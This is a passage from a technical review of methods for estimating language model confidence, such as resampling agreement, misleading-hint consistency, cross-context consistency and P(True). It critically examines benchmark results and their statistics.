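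They then tried the test on real text. They gave LLaMA 7B a passage with a possible next token, followed by the same passage again, and measured how strongly it settled on a next token. They used this to predict where a 30-billion-parameter model would be confident, as a stand-in for the text having one right continuation. The AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for a baseline that used only the small model's original uncertainty. The test requires token probabilities, and it failed on another model family, Pythia. It also depended on formatting. In a comparison of separators, leaving out the marker between the two copies reduced the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56.

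Induced consistency uses the same idea, but the guarantee does not apply to it. Its hint is always a competing answer and is often presented as authoritative, which an earlier answer is not. It also lowers the confidence score whenever the model changes its answer, even if both answers are right, as when the model switches from "Royalists" to "Parliamentarians" after a hint. Induced consistency therefore does not solve the problem of several good answers.

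A hint toward a rival answer may reveal a difference in confidence that resampling misses. Suppose a model gives one answer a 99% chance and another a 99.99% chance. Five repeats will almost always match in both cases, so both answers get a consistency score of 1.0. Suppose the model then treats a hint as evidence that multiplies the odds of the rival answer by 1,000. The odds go from 99 to 1 in favor of the first answer to about 10 to 1 against it, while the second answer is still ahead by about 10 to 1, so the model will usually change the first answer and keep the second. This works only if the model gives a hint about the same weight each time. If it defers to the user, both answers will change. A false answer that the model holds at 99.99% will also usually survive the hint.

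### Agreement across contexts

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, justify changing the prompt in terms of logic. They picture a model as a mixture of views of the world. Each view marks every basic fact true or false and has some probability. A prompt f entails a response g if g is true in every view where f is true. When this holds only in part, the entailment probability is

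P(f entails g) = 1 − (total probability of the views where f is true and g is false).

If views with a total probability of 30% have the *Great Eastern* floating in 1857, the model supports the answer 1858 with probability 0.7.

Nobody can list a model's views, and Wu and colleagues concede that estimating the probabilities of those views directly is ill-defined. They instead treat different contexts as samples from different views. One of their examples puts the remark "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The remark is on topic but does not help answer the question. If the model's answers agree across many such contexts, Wu and colleagues take the entailment probability to be high.

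The argument is weak where it assumes that changing the context changes which views the model draws on. A general remark about artists changes the model's input, but it is hard to see why it should make the model answer from a different set of beliefs about Rosalía. The formula also mishandles questions with false premises. If the model rejects the premise in 90% of its views, every possible answer gets an entailment probability of at least 0.9, because views in which f is false count in the answer's favor. Even a perfect estimate would measure what the model's views support, which may be false.

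C3 (cross-contextual consistency) is 1 minus a normalized distance between a model's answers with and without added contexts, using 30 answers from each condition. Unlike a misleading hint, the added contexts name no rival answer, so they give the model no suggestion to follow. By C3's definition, a model that guesses among ten years in the same proportions under both conditions gets a perfect score. Two samples of 30 guesses will usually differ by chance, which could lower the measured score, but the argument doesn't rely on this sampling noise. The case for C3 therefore rests mainly on its benchmark results, which were better than those of plain resampling.

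### How much five repeats can show

If an answer's true match rate is p, and the M repeats are independent, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/M).

For a true match rate of p = 0.7 and M = 5 samples, the standard error of the observed match rate is about 0.20. Even a perfect score can mislead, since an answer with a true match rate of only 0.55 will match all five times in about one case out of twenty.

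This noise limits how well the score can rank answers. If every right answer had a match rate of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.7, the true rates would separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Estimating the rates from five repeats gives an AUROC of only 0.78, and using twenty repeats raises it to 0.95. A modest result with small M may therefore reflect too few repeats rather than a flaw in the underlying idea.

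Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, are less concerned about small samples. Five answers can split in only seven ways, from all the same to all different, but they argue that the useful distinction is between full agreement and any disagreement. Their score, based on the spread of five answers, had AUROCs from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 130 prompts per model and did not try more than five answers per prompt. GPT-4o made so few errors that the 95% interval for its AUROC ran from 0.51 to 0.77, so their results don't show whether five answers are enough.

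### Errors that repeat

Taking more samples does not reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer given at temperature 0 and repeated, with the same meaning, in all 15 samples at temperature 0.5. The paper counts such errors on science and trivia questions for Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

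Semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 when all the wrong answers were inconsistent errors, and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were all self-consistent errors. The low figures follow largely from how self-consistent errors are defined. These errors hardly vary, while some right answers do, so the errors can look more certain. The count across model sizes is the more important finding, although the models date from 2024 and a count on current ones could differ.

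Even a few self-consistent errors limit how likely an answer with a perfect score is to be right. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 70 are right, and 80% of those match on all five repeats. So do 1% of the errors that tend to vary between repeats. If all 30 errors are of this kind, an answer with a perfect score has a 99% chance of being right. If 10 of them are self-consistent instead, 56 right answers and about 10 wrong ones get a perfect score, and the chance falls to 85%. More repeats would rule out only the few varying errors that match by chance. Adding hints to the prompt might change some of the self-consistent errors, but Tan and colleagues sampled only unchanged prompts.

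### Self-probing as a noisy test

Self-probing asks for a judgment instead of another answer, so it could in principle catch an error that the model always makes. Bayes' rule gives its value. Say that an answer passes the probe if the model's confidence in it is above some cutoff. Let b be the share of answers that are right to begin with, s the share of right answers that pass, and w the share of wrong answers that pass. Then

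P(right, given a pass) = bs / (bs + (1 − b)w).

Suppose that b is 70% and s is 95%. The result then depends heavily on w:

| Wrong answers that pass | Chance of being right after a pass | Chance of being right after a fail | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 37% | 0.575 |
| 30% | 88% | 14% | 0.825 |

In the top row, a pass raises confidence by only three percentage points. A fail is more informative, but fewer than 10% of the answers fail.

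A probe can pass a wrong answer because the check is lax or because the model repeats its mistake when checking. Suppose the probe passes every repeated error and 10% of the others. If w, the share of wrong answers that pass, is 80%, then the model repeats about 78% of its errors when checking. If w is 30%, it repeats about 22%. Some evidence suggests that checking is generally easier than answering, but this helps little when both rely on the same false belief.

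Repeating the probe reduces careless errors but not errors shared across passes. With a w of 30%, two independent passes would raise the chance of being right to 96%. If 22% of the model's errors recur on every pass, two passes raise it to only 90%. The same limit applies when self-probing is combined with consistency, since a firmly held false belief can pass both.

Tan and colleagues found some evidence of shared error when they tested P(True), a close relative of self-probing that reads the model's verdict from token probabilities. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.09 to 0.15 lower on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones. The AUROC on self-consistent errors still ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, so checking caught some mistakes that resampling could not. A user would have to measure s and w for a text-only probe on marked answers, because they can't be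 read from these figures.

Another model may share fewer of the errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues used this to build a better detector, but it requires access to the second model's internal activations. A user with only text could paste the question and answer into a different company's model. This check may miss more than 9.6% of such errors, because a model may accept a wrong answer that it would never have produced itself.

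## Self-evaluation when the model's probabilities can be read

Self-probing descends from P(True), the probability a model assigns to the label "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They worked at Anthropic, where they could read every probability their models computed. They found that large models could often distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, but someone who sees only text lacks several of the conditions behind that result.

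The study used models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Nearly all its results come from pretrained models, which were trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants.

### From multiple choice to true or false

Kadavath and colleagues started with multiple-choice tests, labeling the options with letters and comparing the letters' probabilities. Each option then corresponds to a single token, which avoids the problem of one answer having many wordings. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the whole option. With letters, the largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and even on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size, and it was better when the prompt contained a few worked examples (few-shot prompting) than when it contained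 none (zero-shot prompting).

The researchers then replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above". On MMLU, accuracy fell sharply and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against the new option, and twenty worked examples did not help.

A likely reason is that to choose "none of the above", a model must judge every listed answer false, and it can rank answers well without being able to do this reliably. With only concrete options, the model just has to decide which one fits best, and its probabilities add up to 1 even if every option is wrong. If a question about the launch of the *Great Eastern* offered only 1843 and 1866, one of those years would have to get at least 50%. The finding is about models from 2022, and newer ones may handle "none of the above" better.

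A true-or-false question also requires an absolute judgment, but about only one answer. For each BIG Bench question, Kadavath and colleagues took the correct option and a random wrong one and asked about each separately. The largest model was well calibrated on these questions except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

### Judging the model's own answers

In the main experiment, the models judged answers they had generated themselves at temperature 1. The questions came from five sources: TriviaQA (trivia), Lambada (a missing word in a story), GSM8K (school math problems in words), HumanEval (short Python programs) and a set of arithmetic problems. The prompt had this form, shown here with the ship question:

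```
Question: In which year was the Great Eastern launched?
Proposed Answer: 1858
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The researcher reads the probabilities the model gives the two labels as the next token, so the model does not have to write anything. Some programs also rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1. Phalod (2026) does this in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, after adding together the probabilities of variants such as "True" and "TRUE". If "True" has a probability of 0.72 and "False" has 0.18, the rescaled P(True) is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8.

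Zero-shot P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, but it could still separate right answers from wrong ones. In one set of results in the appendix, the largest model's scores differed noticeably between right and wrong answers, yet almost all its arithmetic answers scored above 0.5. A cutoff of 0.5 would therefore have accepted nearly every arithmetic error, although a higher cutoff might have rejected many of them.

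The label "zero-shot" is a little misleading for those results, because the prompt for every task contained the same six worked examples, on trivia, arithmetic and missing words. Kadavath and colleagues used the first version they tried.

With twenty worked examples from the task, P(True) became reasonably well calibrated, but its AUROC improved much less, possibly because the examples mainly show the model how often answers to such questions are right. The model could then shift all its scores toward that rate without changing their order. A user with twenty marked answers could get some of the same benefit by relabelling the scores.

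A model probably finds its own answers harder to judge than the options in a test. A random wrong option may look absurd to the model, but it already found its own wrong answers fairly likely when it generated them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that such answers lie close to the model's boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model is overconfident about them. They also had models of each size judge answers from models of other sizes. Larger models were better judges, and judges of every size found answers from smaller models easier to classify, so a large model can check a small model's answers more easily than its own.

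### Showing the model several of its answers

The models were better at judging an answer when they could see alternatives. Kadavath and colleagues generated five answers to a question, listed them all in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and asked the model to judge one of them. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the model has to judge the answer James Monroe. The list contains Thomas Jefferson twice, and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each.

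A list of sampled answers puts the proposed answer next to the alternatives and shows how often the model produced each one, which is the information self-consistency uses. Combining the list with twenty worked examples gave the best Brier score on every task. The list helped a lot on short answers but less on GSM8K and HumanEval, where the answers are long.

Repetition may be less informative for long answers because two correct programs can look different. In a separate test, Kadavath and colleagues measured how much 200 answers to each question varied. On HumanEval, this variation became a worse predictor of success as the models got larger, because larger models wrote more varied correct programs.

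Someone who can see only the model's text can copy the method by generating four extra answers per question and pasting them into the self-probing prompt. This is unlikely to help with an error that the model makes every time, because the list of answers would contain the same wrong answer five times, which might even raise the score.

### Does checking improve faster than answering?

Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that models' ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them. If so, self-probing would work better with newer models, because they would be better at catching their own mistakes.

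The growing difference is weak evidence by itself, because it also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Suppose a judge always passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones:

| Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of answers that pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| 30% | 53% | 23 points |
| 60% | 80% | 20 points |

If a model's accuracy rises from 5% to 30% while its judging stays the same, the difference more than triples. The smaller models in the study got almost everything wrong on GSM8K and HumanEval, so higher accuracy probably explains some of the growth on those tasks. Brier scores can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model that is nearly always wrong can get an excellent score by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

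The comparison between judges of different sizes is stronger evidence, because AUROC does not depend directly on the share of right answers. Larger models' answers were harder to judge, but these models were also better at judging their own answers, so checking improved with size. It is harder to establish whether checking improved faster than answering, because the two abilities have no common scale.

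### The temperature fix for tuned models

Chat assistants are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models tuned this way. The models' probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, which did not surprise the researchers, because this training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

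With only two labels, dividing the logits by 2.5 raises the odds to the power 1/2.5. A probability of 99% becomes 86%, and 90% becomes 71%, while the AUROC stays the same.

One temperature worked for all three tests, so the training seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence in a fairly regular way. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that changing the temperature cannot correct. There is no reason to expect a temperature of 2.5 to be right for a current model.

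### What a text-only user cannot copy

When a model writes "95%", the user sees that number but not the probabilities the model assigned to it and its alternatives. The model may have given "95" a probability of 60% and "70" a probability of 30%, but the reply would look the same if it had been certain to write 95. Raising the temperature would only make the model write other numbers more often.

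The user can still apply the formula to the written number, which turns 95% into 76%. But choosing the size of the correction requires answers already marked right or wrong, and the correction cannot separate answers with the same score. Such ties are common in some models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters are simply asked for a percentage, they give a number near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A measure computed from the logits separated right answers from wrong substantially better.

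The confidence a model writes down also differs from its internal probability by more than rounding. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found only a weak correlation between the two for individual answers. One GPT model showed a clear overall trend on one dataset and almost no relationship on another.

A user could estimate P(True) by asking for a one-word verdict many times and taking the fraction of answers that are "True". Twenty calls would give only a rough estimate. Tuned models often give extreme probabilities, and distinguishing 0.99 from 0.999 would take hundreds of calls. If the model reasons before each verdict, the fraction instead measures how often its reasoning ends in "True".

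Ordinary self-probing lacks two other conditions present in the 2022 results. The well-calibrated scores came from prompts with twenty worked examples, but the self-probing prompt has none. A user can add examples only if they already have marked answers to similar questions. The main results also came from models without chat training, while almost everyone now uses models that have had a lot of it.

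### P(True) and stated confidence on newer models

In tests from 2025 and 2026, neither P(True) nor stated confidence consistently performed better. The tests mostly used fairly small models with public weights, because the leading commercial models do not return the probabilities.

The name "P(True)" has also become ambiguous. Meyer and colleagues use it for a number that the model writes in a second call, without access to logits. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) uses it for the model's self-assessed probability in a second turn, but the description does not make clear whether Voss read this from token probabilities. On a hard set of questions about tables, this score had a lower AUROC than stated confidence for four of five models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, its AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.76 for stated confidence, so wrong answers tended to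 have higher P(True) scores than right ones. Without knowing how the score was obtained, we cannot count these results as replications of the 2022 method.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared the two scores on three of the tasks from the 2022 study. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Each cell gives the AUROC of P(True), followed by that of stated confidence:

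| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.86 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.59 | 0.64 / 0.66 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.37 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.49 / 0.52 | 0.63 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.36 / 0.41 |

P(True) did better than stated confidence in seven of the twelve comparisons, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, and most of the differences there are small compared with the margin of error. The trivia result for Qwen3-4B resembles the zero-shot finding from 2022. P(True) ranked the answers very well, but its ECE was 0.53, compared with 0.20 for stated confidence. On the Llama models, neither score was very useful for trivia.

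P(True) has a clearer advantage when the aim is to choose between several answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine tuned models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on math and reasoning questions. When a right and a wrong answer to the same question were compared, P(True) was higher for the right answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a written score from 0 to 100.

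An ordinary AUROC may not show this difference. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to every answer on easy questions and 5% to every answer on hard ones, and is right that often in each group. Its scores are perfectly calibrated and have a high AUROC, but they cannot help choose between two answers to the same question. Across questions, Taubenfeld and colleagues found neither score clearly better after rescaling both. P(True) had the better ECE (0.030 against 0.046), but the written score had the better Brier score (0.173 against 0.182).

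The scores then served as weights in a vote among ten answers. An unweighted vote needed 18.6 answers on average to match the accuracy of weighting by P(True), and 14.4 to match weighting by the written score. The written score improved the vote, but less than P(True) did.

P(True) and stated confidence can both be weak predictors of correctness on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.19 for P(True) and 0.21 for stated confidence, where 0 means no relationship. The difference between the two is too small to be meaningful with only 50 questions.

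Phalod compared P(True) with the probability of the answer itself, which requires no extra call, on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, using P(True) instead of the answer's probability raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.56 to 0.89. On TruthfulQA, it raised the AUROC only from 0.59 to 0.67. For a DeepSeek model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, P(True) reduced the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.61 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. A judge that shares the misconceptions behind the wrong answers would produce this pattern, but Phalod did not isolate the cause. Rewording the true-or-false prompt also changed one small model's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62.

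In conversations, P(True) can be far from the model's actual accuracy, and it can rise when the model has received no useful information. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models clues one at a time and measured the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy at each stage. The gap was smaller for P(True) than for the simplest form of stated confidence in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but it was still between 32 and 80 percentage points. In a city-guessing game, adding an exchange with no useful information raised the average P(True) of Qwen2.5-72B from 52% to 67%.

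Part of the problem may be the P(True) question itself. After two clues, many cities may still fit, and a model can rate its guess as plausible even if it can't rule out the others. Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model whether the clues were enough to show that its guess was the only correct answer, and again read the probability from the logits. For Llama 3.1 70B, this reduced the gap in the city game from 80 points to 5. For Qwen2.5-72B, however, the gap was slightly larger with the new question than with P(True) on two of the four datasets.

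## Benchmarks of answers under hints, rewording and added context

In the benchmark that introduced induced consistency, the method did not have a higher AUROC than self-consistency on questions with known answers, as it should if misleading hints reveal doubt that plain repetition misses. Later researchers have tried gentler changes, such as rewording a question or putting a neutral sentence before it. These usually do slightly better than plain repetition, but part of the gain may come from extra samples or from training on graded answers.

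### Hints against plain repetition

Xiong and colleagues used eight public question sets in five areas: arithmetic, commonsense, symbolic reasoning, professional law and business ethics. They tested five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, all of them now several generations old. The comparison of sampling methods was narrower, with only GPT-3.5 and one question set from each area:

- GSM8K, the school math problems, which have a number as the answer
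- Date Understanding, where the model works out a date from a short description
- StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning
- the professional law and business ethics questions from MMLU, which have four options each

The researchers collected five responses to each question in three ways: with misleading hints, with the same prompt at temperature 0.7, and with paraphrased prompts. The model reasoned step by step each time, and the score was the share of answers that matched. For comparison, they took a single response with a stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC for each question set, with the average ECE in the last row.

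| Questions | Misleading hints | Plain repeats | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Business ethics | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Date Understanding | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| StrategyQA | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Professional law | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Average AUROC | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Average ECE | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

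Asking several times was clearly better than asking once for a confidence score. But hints were worse than plain repeats on three of the five sets, and better by less than 0.01 AUROC on the other two. Some of these differences could be chance, since business ethics has only 100 questions and each AUROC in that row has a standard error of about 0.05. Still, the table gives no evidence that hints are better than plain repeats at ranking answers.

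GSM8K accounts for much of the advantage over stated confidence. Without it, the average AUROC is 0.65 for hints and 0.68 for both plain repeats and paraphrases. Agreement scores suit arithmetic because a wrong answer can be almost any number, so wrong answers rarely match, whereas two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always do. The number of options is only part of the explanation, because plain repeats did much better on business ethics than on law, and both have four options. GPT-3.5 got only about half the law questions right, and it may have repeated the same mistake about a legal rule each time it answered a question.

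Hints gave a slightly better average ECE than plain repeats, mostly because of law, where ECE was 0.18 with hints and 0.26 with plain repeats. A model that is right half the time but usually repeats the same answer gets confidence scores that are too high, and hints probably lower them by making it change some answers. Anyone with answers marked right or wrong could get the same benefit by recalibrating the scores from plain repeats, while keeping the better AUROC of plain repeats.

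Paraphrasing had an ECE of 0.35 on GSM8K. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 got 80% of these problems right, so scores that were too high could account for at most 0.20 of the error. The rest must come from scores that were too low, which means that many right answers failed to match the answers to the paraphrased problems. The paraphrases may have changed the problems, since carelessly rewording a phrase like "half that much white fiber" can change the answer.

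### A cheaper rival, and a mixture

With the Top-K prompt, the model gives several guesses and a probability for each. This did surprisingly well for a single call, with an average AUROC of 0.65, not far below the 0.70 for five hinted responses. Without GSM8K, its average was 0.67, slightly above that of the hinted responses on the same datasets.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the scores apply to different answers. The Top-K prompt leaves no room for reasoning, and with it GPT-3.5 got only 23% of the GSM8K problems right. A user who chose this prompt for its confidence scores would have got far worse answers. Xiong and colleagues also report two sets of Top-K results for GSM8K and Date Understanding, so the average ECE is either 0.18 or 0.25, depending on which set is used.

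Weighting each response by its stated confidence, as in the Avg-Conf formula, helped a little on GPT-3.5. The average AUROC rose by less than 0.01 with hints, remaining at 0.70 after rounding, and from 0.73 to 0.75 with plain repeats. The average ECE improved more, to 0.14 with hints and 0.15 with plain repeats, probably because five unweighted responses can produce only a few distinct confidence values and the weights allow values in between.

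The same formula gave inconsistent results on GPT-4. Xiong and colleagues combined it with the Top-K prompt and plain repeats on six question sets. The average AUROC was 0.67 with or without the weights, but their effect varied widely between sets. On business ethics, the weights raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.84. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, they reduced it from 0.84 to 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

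### Stronger hints and more hints

One practical question is how forcefully to suggest the wrong answer. Xiong and colleagues conclude that hesitant hints work best. Their evidence comes from GPT-3.5 on StrategyQA:

| Type of hint | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Weak claim ("I vaguely remember the answer is") | 0.620 | 0.197 |
| Strong claim ("Undoubtedly the answer is") | 0.614 | 0.195 |
| External source ("Wikipedia claims that the answer is") | 0.608 | 0.182 |

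The AUROCs differ by at most 0.012, and ranking by ECE reverses the order. When the researchers combined agreement with stated confidence, the AUROCs were 0.654, 0.646 and 0.634, the same AUROC order as before. This only weakly confirms the order, because the test used the same model, questions and hints.

Their explanation is reasonable. If a model is moderately confident in a right answer, an emphatic hint or a cited authority may make it switch, which lowers the score even though the original answer was right. But StrategyQA is a poor test of this because its yes-or-no questions allow only one wrong answer each. The experiment therefore could not show whether a forceful hint has a different effect when the suggested answer is plausible than when it is absurd. This evidence gives users no good reason to prefer one family of hints.

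Using more hints helped more reliably than changing their tone, and AUROC rose as the number of responses increased to 13. For each number of hints, the researchers drew five random sets and averaged the results. The variation between sets shrank as the sets grew, but this overstates how stable the results from larger sets are, because two large sets drawn from only twelve hint templates will be nearly the same.

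Xiong and colleagues judged the differences between sampling methods to be minimal, so they advised practitioners to repeat the prompt unchanged, which is simpler than adding hints.

### Putting a neutral sentence in front

Cross-contextual consistency (C3), described earlier, compares a model's answers to a question with and without a neutral sentence on the same topic placed before it. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the sentences and discarded any too similar to ones they already had. All the models answered at temperature 1.

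The main test covered 16 models from the GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. These are much newer than GPT-3.5, though not current. The table gives the average AUROC over all 16.

| Benchmark | C3 | Plain repeats | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (math word problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (short biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (Python programs) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.528 |
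| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (five options) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.542 |
| High-school statistics (four options) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.496 |

C3 had the highest average on every benchmark, leading plain repeats by 0.015 to 0.079. The averages differed far more between benchmarks, so the type of question matters much more than whether the prompts contain an extra sentence.

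C3's lead also varies across models. On CommonsenseQA, C3 beat plain repeats for all 16 models. On SimpleQA, plain repeats did better for five models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and both Gemini models, and tied with C3 for one. The average in the table may therefore be too favorable to C3 for someone using a leading commercial model to look up facts.

Part of the lead could come from extra samples. C3 uses 60 answers per question, while Wu and colleagues don't say how many samples, K, the baselines used. C3 had twice as many answers if K was 30, and twelve times as many if K was 5. More samples alone can improve a ranking a great deal, as in the earlier example with five and twenty repeats. A fair test would give both methods 60 answers. Without one, we can't tell how much the sentences contributed.

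The AUROCs also measure something slightly different from what most users want to know, which is whether the one answer they have is right. The researchers count a question as right if the model answered it correctly in at least half the samples, so the AUROCs show how well the score predicts whether the model usually answers correctly. A question that the model gets right 60% of the time counts as right, even though 40% of the answers to it are wrong.

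### What the sentences seem to do

Wu and colleagues tried other sources for the added text on SimpleQA. Sentences from Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, gave an AUROC of 0.833, slightly above the 0.823 for sentences from GPT-4.1. Random passages from the web gave 0.801, still above the 0.792 for plain repeats. Neither alternative needs much compute. Qwen3-8B produced 6,000 usable sentences for 200 questions in about half an hour on one graphics processor, and random passages only need to be copied.

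These results also raise doubts about the theory. If a sentence on the topic worked by drawing out a different view of the facts, an unrelated passage should work much less well, but the difference was only about 0.02. Almost any change to the input may be enough, or much of the gain may come from the additional answers.

A simpler formula avoids a flaw in C3, which gives consistent guessing a perfect score. It compares every answer from one condition with every answer from the other and takes the share of pairs that match, so a model that guesses evenly among ten years gets 0.1. On SimpleQA, its AUROC was 0.813, only 0.01 lower than C3's, so it is the better version to use.

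The calibration figures are harder to accept. On SimpleQA, C3's average ECE was 0.166, compared with 0.393 for plain repeats, but these numbers don't fit the printed formula, which for short answers comes to

C3 = 1 − ½(a + b − 2c),

where a is the average agreement among the plain answers, b is the agreement among the answers with added sentences, and c is the agreement between the two groups. Take Gemma 3 4B. The ECE of its stated confidence was 0.952. If the model was overconfident, as these models generally were, it got at most about 5% of the questions right. An ECE of 0.193 for C3 then means that its average C3 score was at most 0.24. Plain repeats had an ECE of 0.540, which puts a at 0.59 or less. For the formula to give 0.24, b would have to be at least 0.93.

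If the experiment had used the printed formula, a small model that often changed its answer to an unchanged question would have to agree with itself almost perfectly when each prompt began with a different sentence. That is very unlikely, so the experiment probably scaled the distance differently. A different scaling could leave the order of the scores, and so the AUROC, unchanged, which makes the AUROCs the safer numbers to use.

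### Larger models and stable mistakes

Wu and colleagues report that C3 becomes more informative as models get larger. Within the Llama family, this holds on some benchmarks. On the biographies, the AUROC rose from 0.70 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.92 for the 405-billion-parameter model, and it also rose on math and commonsense questions.

On SimpleQA, the AUROC fell from 0.94 for the smallest model to 0.67 for the largest. The 0.94 means little because the smallest model got almost none of the questions right, but the model with 70 billion parameters still had an AUROC of 0.89. Plain repeats also fell, from 0.83 at 70 billion parameters to 0.64 at 405 billion. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that as a model improves, more of its remaining mistakes are ones it repeats. This is only one model on one benchmark, but it is a reason not to assume that agreement scores improve with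 newer models.

Stable mistakes also help explain the poor results on statistics. Wu and colleagues plotted the stability of each question's answers against the models' average performance on it. The models were consistently right on many statistics questions but consistently wrong on a cluster of others. Their example of a statistics question is what happens to a standard deviation when every value rises by the same amount. A model that has learned that it rises too will give the same wrong option whether or not the prompt begins with a remark about statistics.

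Results also varied widely between models around the average of 0.597. C3's AUROC on these questions was 0.75 for GPT-4.1 and 0.79 for the largest Llama model, but only 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt required a single-letter answer. A model with room for calculations would probably make fewer and different errors, so these figures are weak evidence of how well C3 would work on a model that reasons first.

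### Rewording the question or its passage

In the same study, paraphrasing has an average AUROC of 0.773 on SimpleQA, lower than plain repeats, but this figure deserves no weight. On SVAMP, the AUROC for paraphrasing is exactly 0.020 below that of plain repeats for all 16 models. On SimpleQA, the difference varies between models, but within each model ECE, AUROC and two other measures all improve or all worsen by the same amount, to within about 0.001. These measures are calculated in different ways, so separate experiments would almost never produce this pattern. It may be a processing error, but whatever the cause, the rest of the study's table should also be treated with some caution.

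Better evidence on rewording comes from Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*. They changed each prompt in several ways and let a small statistical model decide how much each type of change should count:

- leaving the prompt unchanged and sampling again
- translating it into French and back into English
- moving sentences that contain names to other places in the text
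- repeating one of those sentences
- removing very common words, such as "the" and "are"

For each type of change, the researchers collected five answers, counted how many different meanings they had and measured how much their wording overlapped. A sixth test split longer responses in two and checked whether the halves contradicted each other. All these measurements went into a logistic regression, which multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability. The researchers set the weights using 1,000 answers already marked right or wrong.

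The table shows the AUROCs for GPT-4, the strongest model tested. The second column gives the best of seven scores that need no marked answers.

| Questions | Best untrained score | Trained on 250 answers | Trained on 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| SQuAD (answer is in a passage) | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
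| Natural Questions | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The full method performed best in every case. It also outperformed the untrained scores when they used the same number of queries. The gains were often larger on weaker models. For a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, the method's AUROC on CoQA was 0.92, compared with 0.78 for the best untrained score.

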